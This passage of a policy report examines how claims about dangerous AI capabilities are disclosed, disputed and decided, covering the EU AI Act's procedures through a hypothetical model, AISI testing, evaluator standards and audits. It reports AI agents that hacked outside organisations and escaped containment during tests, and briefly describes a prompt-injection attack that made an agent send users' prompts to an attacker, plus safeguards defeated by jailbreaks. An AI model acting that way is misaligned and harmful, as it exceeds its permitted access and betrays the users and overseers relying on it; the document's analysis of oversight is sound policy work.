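A developer can ignore a report even when the problem does fit. The security company Adversa AI found that it could hide instructions in encrypted text, get an AI agent to decrypt them, and make the agent send a user's prompts to an attacker. Adversa reported this to the AI company xAI on 3 June 2026, and xAI acknowledged the report but gave no plan for a fix. Adversa followed up twice in August, heard nothing, and published on 20 August, eleven weeks after its first report. According to *Policy Pulse*, the technique also worked on Google's Gemini, though much less often by August. A coordination centre could have dealt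 with both companies at once and held them to the same deadline.

Legal protection for testers remains uneven. CISA's guide includes a sample promise for suppliers to treat good-faith research as authorised and not take legal action over it, but the promise binds only the supplier that makes it. US copyright law has an exemption for security research that officials must renew every three years, and researchers and organisations have filed four petitions to renew it for the period starting in October 2027. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to add a separate exemption for research on bias and other harms in generative AI, partly because it thought the main obstacle to such research was companies' control over access to their services.

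Other countries are also moving slowly on legal protection for security researchers. An amendment before the British Parliament in August 2026 would only require the government to review whether good-faith researchers need a legal defence. In Germany, a computer science society has called for changes to a law that makes it a crime to supply some of the tools security testers use. The society pointed to Belgium, Poland and Portugal, which already protect ethical hacking.

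### Why a capability is harder to report than a flaw

Trail of Bits ran the code from CTS Labs and the attack worked, and AMD could run the same code. A dangerous capability, however, is a rate of success under particular conditions, so a coordinator who makes only a few runs might wrongly reject a true report. If a researcher reports that a model takes over a practice network in 5% of runs, the coordinator needs 59 runs with the same model version, scaffold and budget to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A capability report would therefore have to include the number of attempts and the failures, which a software researcher with a working attack can usually leave out.

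CERT/CC's 45-day deadline puts pressure on a supplier to write a fix, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Keeping the report secret for a period then helps only if somebody else uses the time to prepare. The report should therefore go to people who can do that, such as the maintainers of software the model could be used to attack or the companies that make DNA to order. Ideally, the test would happen before the weights come out, as it did with Kimi K3, while the developer can still delay their release.

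The developer of a closed model can change its service for every user at once, whereas AMD had to wait for customers to install updates. But a new filter only blocks access to the ability, and the next jailbreak may restore that access. A report about a closed model would therefore need to stay open, and somebody would have to keep testing the safeguards, for as long as the developer relies on them.

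Publishing proof of a dangerous AI capability is also riskier than publishing a software attack. A software attack becomes less dangerous to publish as customers install the fix, which is why researchers wait. A good protocol for enhancing a pathogen stays dangerous, and CISA's warning that wide sharing leads to leaks applies to it even more strongly. A trusted tester can reproduce the result in private and publish only the conclusion, as Trail of Bits did, but for biology the tester would need suitable experts and secure facilities. Proof that a model can hack may consist of attacks on unfixed flaws in real software. The finder must then take each flaw through ordinary disclosure first, which is why most of Mythos Preview's findings were still secret when Anthropic announced the model. The disclosure system is already under strain, and MITRE blames AI for most of the difficulties that producers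 and users of vulnerability records have had in 2026.

The "disputed" tag would be easier to copy. A public register could list the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the tests OpenAI relied on, and the Midas Project's objection, without waiting for anyone to settle the dispute. Software users can tolerate a permanent disagreement because each can decide whether to install a fix. But when a capability rating determines whether a company may release a model, somebody has to make a decision that binds everyone.

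## Regulators, expert panels and auditors with a mandate to decide

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make binding decisions about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It can fine a company that refuses to let it test a model, and it can order the company to withdraw the model from the EU market. Most other bodies that judge AI models can only advise, or can decide only what a contract allows.

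| Body | What it may decide | What it may see | Who picks it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether a model poses systemic risk, what its developer must do, and fines | Documents, the model, its weights and source code | EU governments and the European Parliament | The developer, to the EU's courts |
| EU scientific panel | Whether to send the Commission a formal alert | What the Commission obtains for it | The Commission | Nobody, since an alert binds no one |
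| Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel (abandoned) | Whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| AISI | Nothing binding | What the developer agrees to show | The UK government | Nobody, since its advice binds no one |
| Private auditor | Its own opinion | What its contract allows | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |

### How the EU classes a model as a systemic risk

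The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, or if the European Commission decides, using criteria in an annex, that its capabilities or effects are equivalent.

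The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. A company can calculate this total from its own records, and the result doesn't depend on how well anyone elicited the model's abilities. But the amount of computing is a rough measure of danger. A developer can remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, without using any less computing. Better training methods can also give a model abilities that once took far more operations, so the Act lets the Commission change the threshold.

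*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Those arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission must reject them if the developer doesn't sufficiently substantiate them. The developer therefore has the burden of proving that its model lacks the relevant capabilities.

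### One contested model, step by step

Suppose that an American company trains a model called Heron, with 120 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Heron is just over the threshold. The company could have calculated this before training began, so its two weeks to notify the Commission may start long before Heron is finished. In its notification, the company argues that Heron is an exception because the model failed all 20 attempts to take over a practice network. The Commission could reasonably reply that 20 failures with one scaffold prove little. Article 52 sets no deadline for that reply. Suppose the Commission accepts the argument and Heron goes on sale in the EU.

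Two months later, university researchers report that Heron, with a better scaffold, took over the same network in three of 20 attempts. The company calls the test unrealistic. The researchers can take their evidence to the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind the suspicion, but the panel doesn't have to prove it.

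The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members for an alert, so 31 would have to support one about Heron. If the panel wanted more information from the company first, the member leading the work would need the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office could still refuse to request the information.

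Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. They are less independent of the Commission, which selects them and helps run their secretariat. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members can start work on an alert themselves but would do it unpaid.

The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert. If it designates Heron as a systemic risk, the company takes on the extra duties. If it decides not to, Articles 51 and 52 give the researchers no way to contest the decision.

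The Commission can also test Heron itself. Article 92 allows this either to check whether a company is following the Act, when its documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. Designating Heron first would therefore avoid a dispute over whether the Commission may run the test.

The European Commission can demand much more access than developers usually give outside testers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published in July, lists the model's weights, its source code and the systems it runs on, and allows all the access that the company's own employees have. The company may not slow the model down or restrict it in ways that spoil the test. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't learn the test questions.

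The Commission may hire outside experts for the testing. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the company, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable, because many of the best evaluators have worked for developers. Heron's maker can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

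Suppose the experts find that Heron succeeds in eight of 50 attempts. That settles whether it can take over this network. The company can still argue that the network had no active defenders and that being able to take it over is not a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may request safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. The Commission has to justify its position, but it doesn't have to show that anyone has used Heron in an attack. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn or recalled "where necessary and appropriate", which gives it a lot of discretion. Alternatively, the company can offer its own safeguards, which the Commission can make binding.

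Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company only if the company intentionally or negligently broke a rule, gave misleading information, ignored a requested measure or withheld access to the model. Heron's skill at hacking isn't grounds for a fine by itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €4 billion could pay up to €120 million.

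Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, so they could check how the eight successes came about. The Commission can keep a model off the market before any of these steps if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

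The company can then go to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to the Act's recitals, it can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the Act. Under general EU law, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Heron's safeguards would normally stay in place during the case. EU judges have traditionally been reluctant to replace a regulator's complex technical assessment with their own, so the company would have a better chance of winning if the Commission had ignored evidence or broken its own procedure than if the two had merely weighed the test results differently.

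Six months after the designation, Heron's maker can request a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again, and by then it may well have replaced Heron. Article 52 offers reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. If the Commission had rejected the company's arguments at the start, Heron would have been in the class because of its training computation, and the article would have given the company no way to request a later review.

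### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission does not appear to have taken any real model through these steps yet, but it has begun asking for documents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

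In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

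The scientific panel helped write the questions. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the companies had to describe every case of a model escaping containment. They also had to say whether any case had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The questions are about how the companies contain and test their models, not about whether the models could hack, which nobody disputes.

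Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

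The companies may have a good legal defence. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before then. Both sets of break-ins happened during internal tests. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so on a literal reading the Commission may never have had authority over that model.

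Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises the views of an analyst named Farrell, who notes that the EU AI Act addresses hacking risks over a model's whole life, including the period before training is complete. Farrell thought this gave the AI Office grounds to seek some oversight of Claude Mythos Preview, but only if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as failures of the risk assessment that the companies should have carried out during internal research.

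The Commission has a further argument in OpenAI's case, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion and was already on sale, which makes it hard to describe as a model awaiting release. OpenAI could reply that it was using this copy for research, with reduced safeguards. The next incident may involve only unreleased models, and then the Commission would have to rely on the more ambitious readings of the Act. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

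The exemption has a sensible purpose, since researchers could hardly experiment if every prototype needed the same paperwork as a finished product. But companies test for dangerous capabilities before release, with safeguards reduced, and the models escaped under these conditions. Under a broad reading of the exemption, the Commission could examine Heron only after it went on sale, and not while its developer was running the riskiest tests.

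The Commission may also struggle to use the powers it clearly has. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026, when the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, answered a question about it, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A thorough evaluation of one model can take a specialist team weeks, so the office will probably rely heavily on outside experts.

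### A US bill that would make the government prove the danger

In the EU, the Commission decides first and the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards. A draft US bill would reverse that order. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, when Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress.

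There is a case for involving a court first. Governments have political reasons to favour some AI companies over others, and a judge could stop an official from blocking a model out of spite or because of one weak test.

It is hard to prove that the danger is "imminent". Heron's eight successes in 50 attempts show what an attacker could do with the model, but not that anyone is about to attack. If its developer planned to publish the weights, the government would have to prove imminent danger before anyone outside the company had the model. The evidence might be better after publication, but nobody could recall the copies.

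The rule also implies a view about which mistakes are worse. If a court required the government to show that danger was more likely than not, the model would stay available until the odds of danger passed 1 to 1. In Kaur's terms, that standard sets L at 1, so releasing a dangerous model would count as no worse than delaying a harmless one.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Besides the burden of proof, they were concerned that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, which could let a developer look for a lenient evaluator, and that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Anthropic had an interest in the draft because the company's models would be subject to it.

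### Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel

Companies can also create a deciding body by contract. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The panel would have judged general ability rather than a specific danger, but the problem was similar because the two companies had opposite interests in the answer.

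OpenAI had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Verification could also end Microsoft's rights to some of OpenAI's research early. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI soon, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. The panel was an improvement on their previous arrangement, under which OpenAI's own board would have made the decision.

But the companies' announcement did not say who would choose the experts, what they could see, how they would vote or whether the loser could appeal. It also did not define AGI, so two careful panels could run the same tests on the same model and reach opposite verdicts. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had once tied the term to $100 billion in profits, but expertise in AI would not help a panel judge whether that threshold had been met.

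In April 2026, before the panel had ever been used, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that removed it. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever its technology can do. The companies could replace a judgement about the model with a fixed date because their dispute was about money. A regulator worried about a model's hacking ability can't do the same, because agreeing on a date doesn't determine when the model becomes dangerous.

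### What happens when an evaluator can only advise

AISI has more technical experience than most regulators, but it has no legal power to make a developer wait for its results. Farrell described the British approach as dependent on developers' goodwill. The approach can still be quick. AISI published hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days, and the government then wrote to business leaders about the risk.

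The release of GPT-5.5 showed the weakness of this arrangement. AISI defeated the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then changed them and released the model before AISI could verify the final configuration.

AISI showed that the safeguards could be broken, which is an existence claim, and OpenAI accepted it. That the repaired safeguards would hold was an inability claim, which needed at least as much testing as the original version had received. The public got only OpenAI's assurance. The repair may have worked, but an outside test of one configuration is weak evidence about another, and the developer controls both the timetable and the version that the testers receive.

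A legal right of access would have helped only partly. The Commission can set a deadline for access and require a version that works well enough to test, but the AI Act doesn't make developers wait for the Commission's approval before an ordinary release. A rule requiring approval would need to limit how long the evaluator could take, because a slow evaluator could otherwise keep a harmless model off the market.

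### Who pays the evaluators and what standards they follow

Governments pay AISI and the experts the Commission appoints, so those evaluators don't lose income if a developer dislikes their findings, whereas private evaluators often do.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has tried to set minimum conditions for this testing. Its AEF-1 standard covers evaluators' independence from the developer, their access to the model, and how openly they report the terms of their work. If a developer offers a small evaluator three days for testing and asks to edit the report, the evaluator can point to the standard. Readers can also see which conditions an evaluation failed to meet.

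AEF-1 is voluntary, though, so a developer can hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it. Evaluators also wrote the standard for their own industry, and might have been reluctant to include rules that would lose them clients. And meeting the standard is better evidence of an evaluator's honesty than of its skill, because an evaluator can be independent, well informed and open about its methods but still be bad at eliciting a model's abilities.

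The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposes more ambitious audits, which would cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who sits on the EU's scientific panel, founded the non-profit to promote outside audits of leading AI companies. Under its proposal, an auditor could check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, which can't be determined by testing the model.

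AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors have limited access and rely on much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they would have enough access to detect deception by the company, so an audit might convince even a rival government. The levels describe how thoroughly someone has checked, so a high level does not mean that the model is safe.

Developers can object that deep access exposes their weights and trade secrets to more people. Critics of the industry worry that a company will choose and pay its own auditor. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Having companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor would remove much of the pressure to please the client. But an auditor also needs a clear standard. If a safety framework is as ambiguous as OpenAI's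 was about long-range autonomy, the auditor would have to choose an interpretation without the authority to do so.
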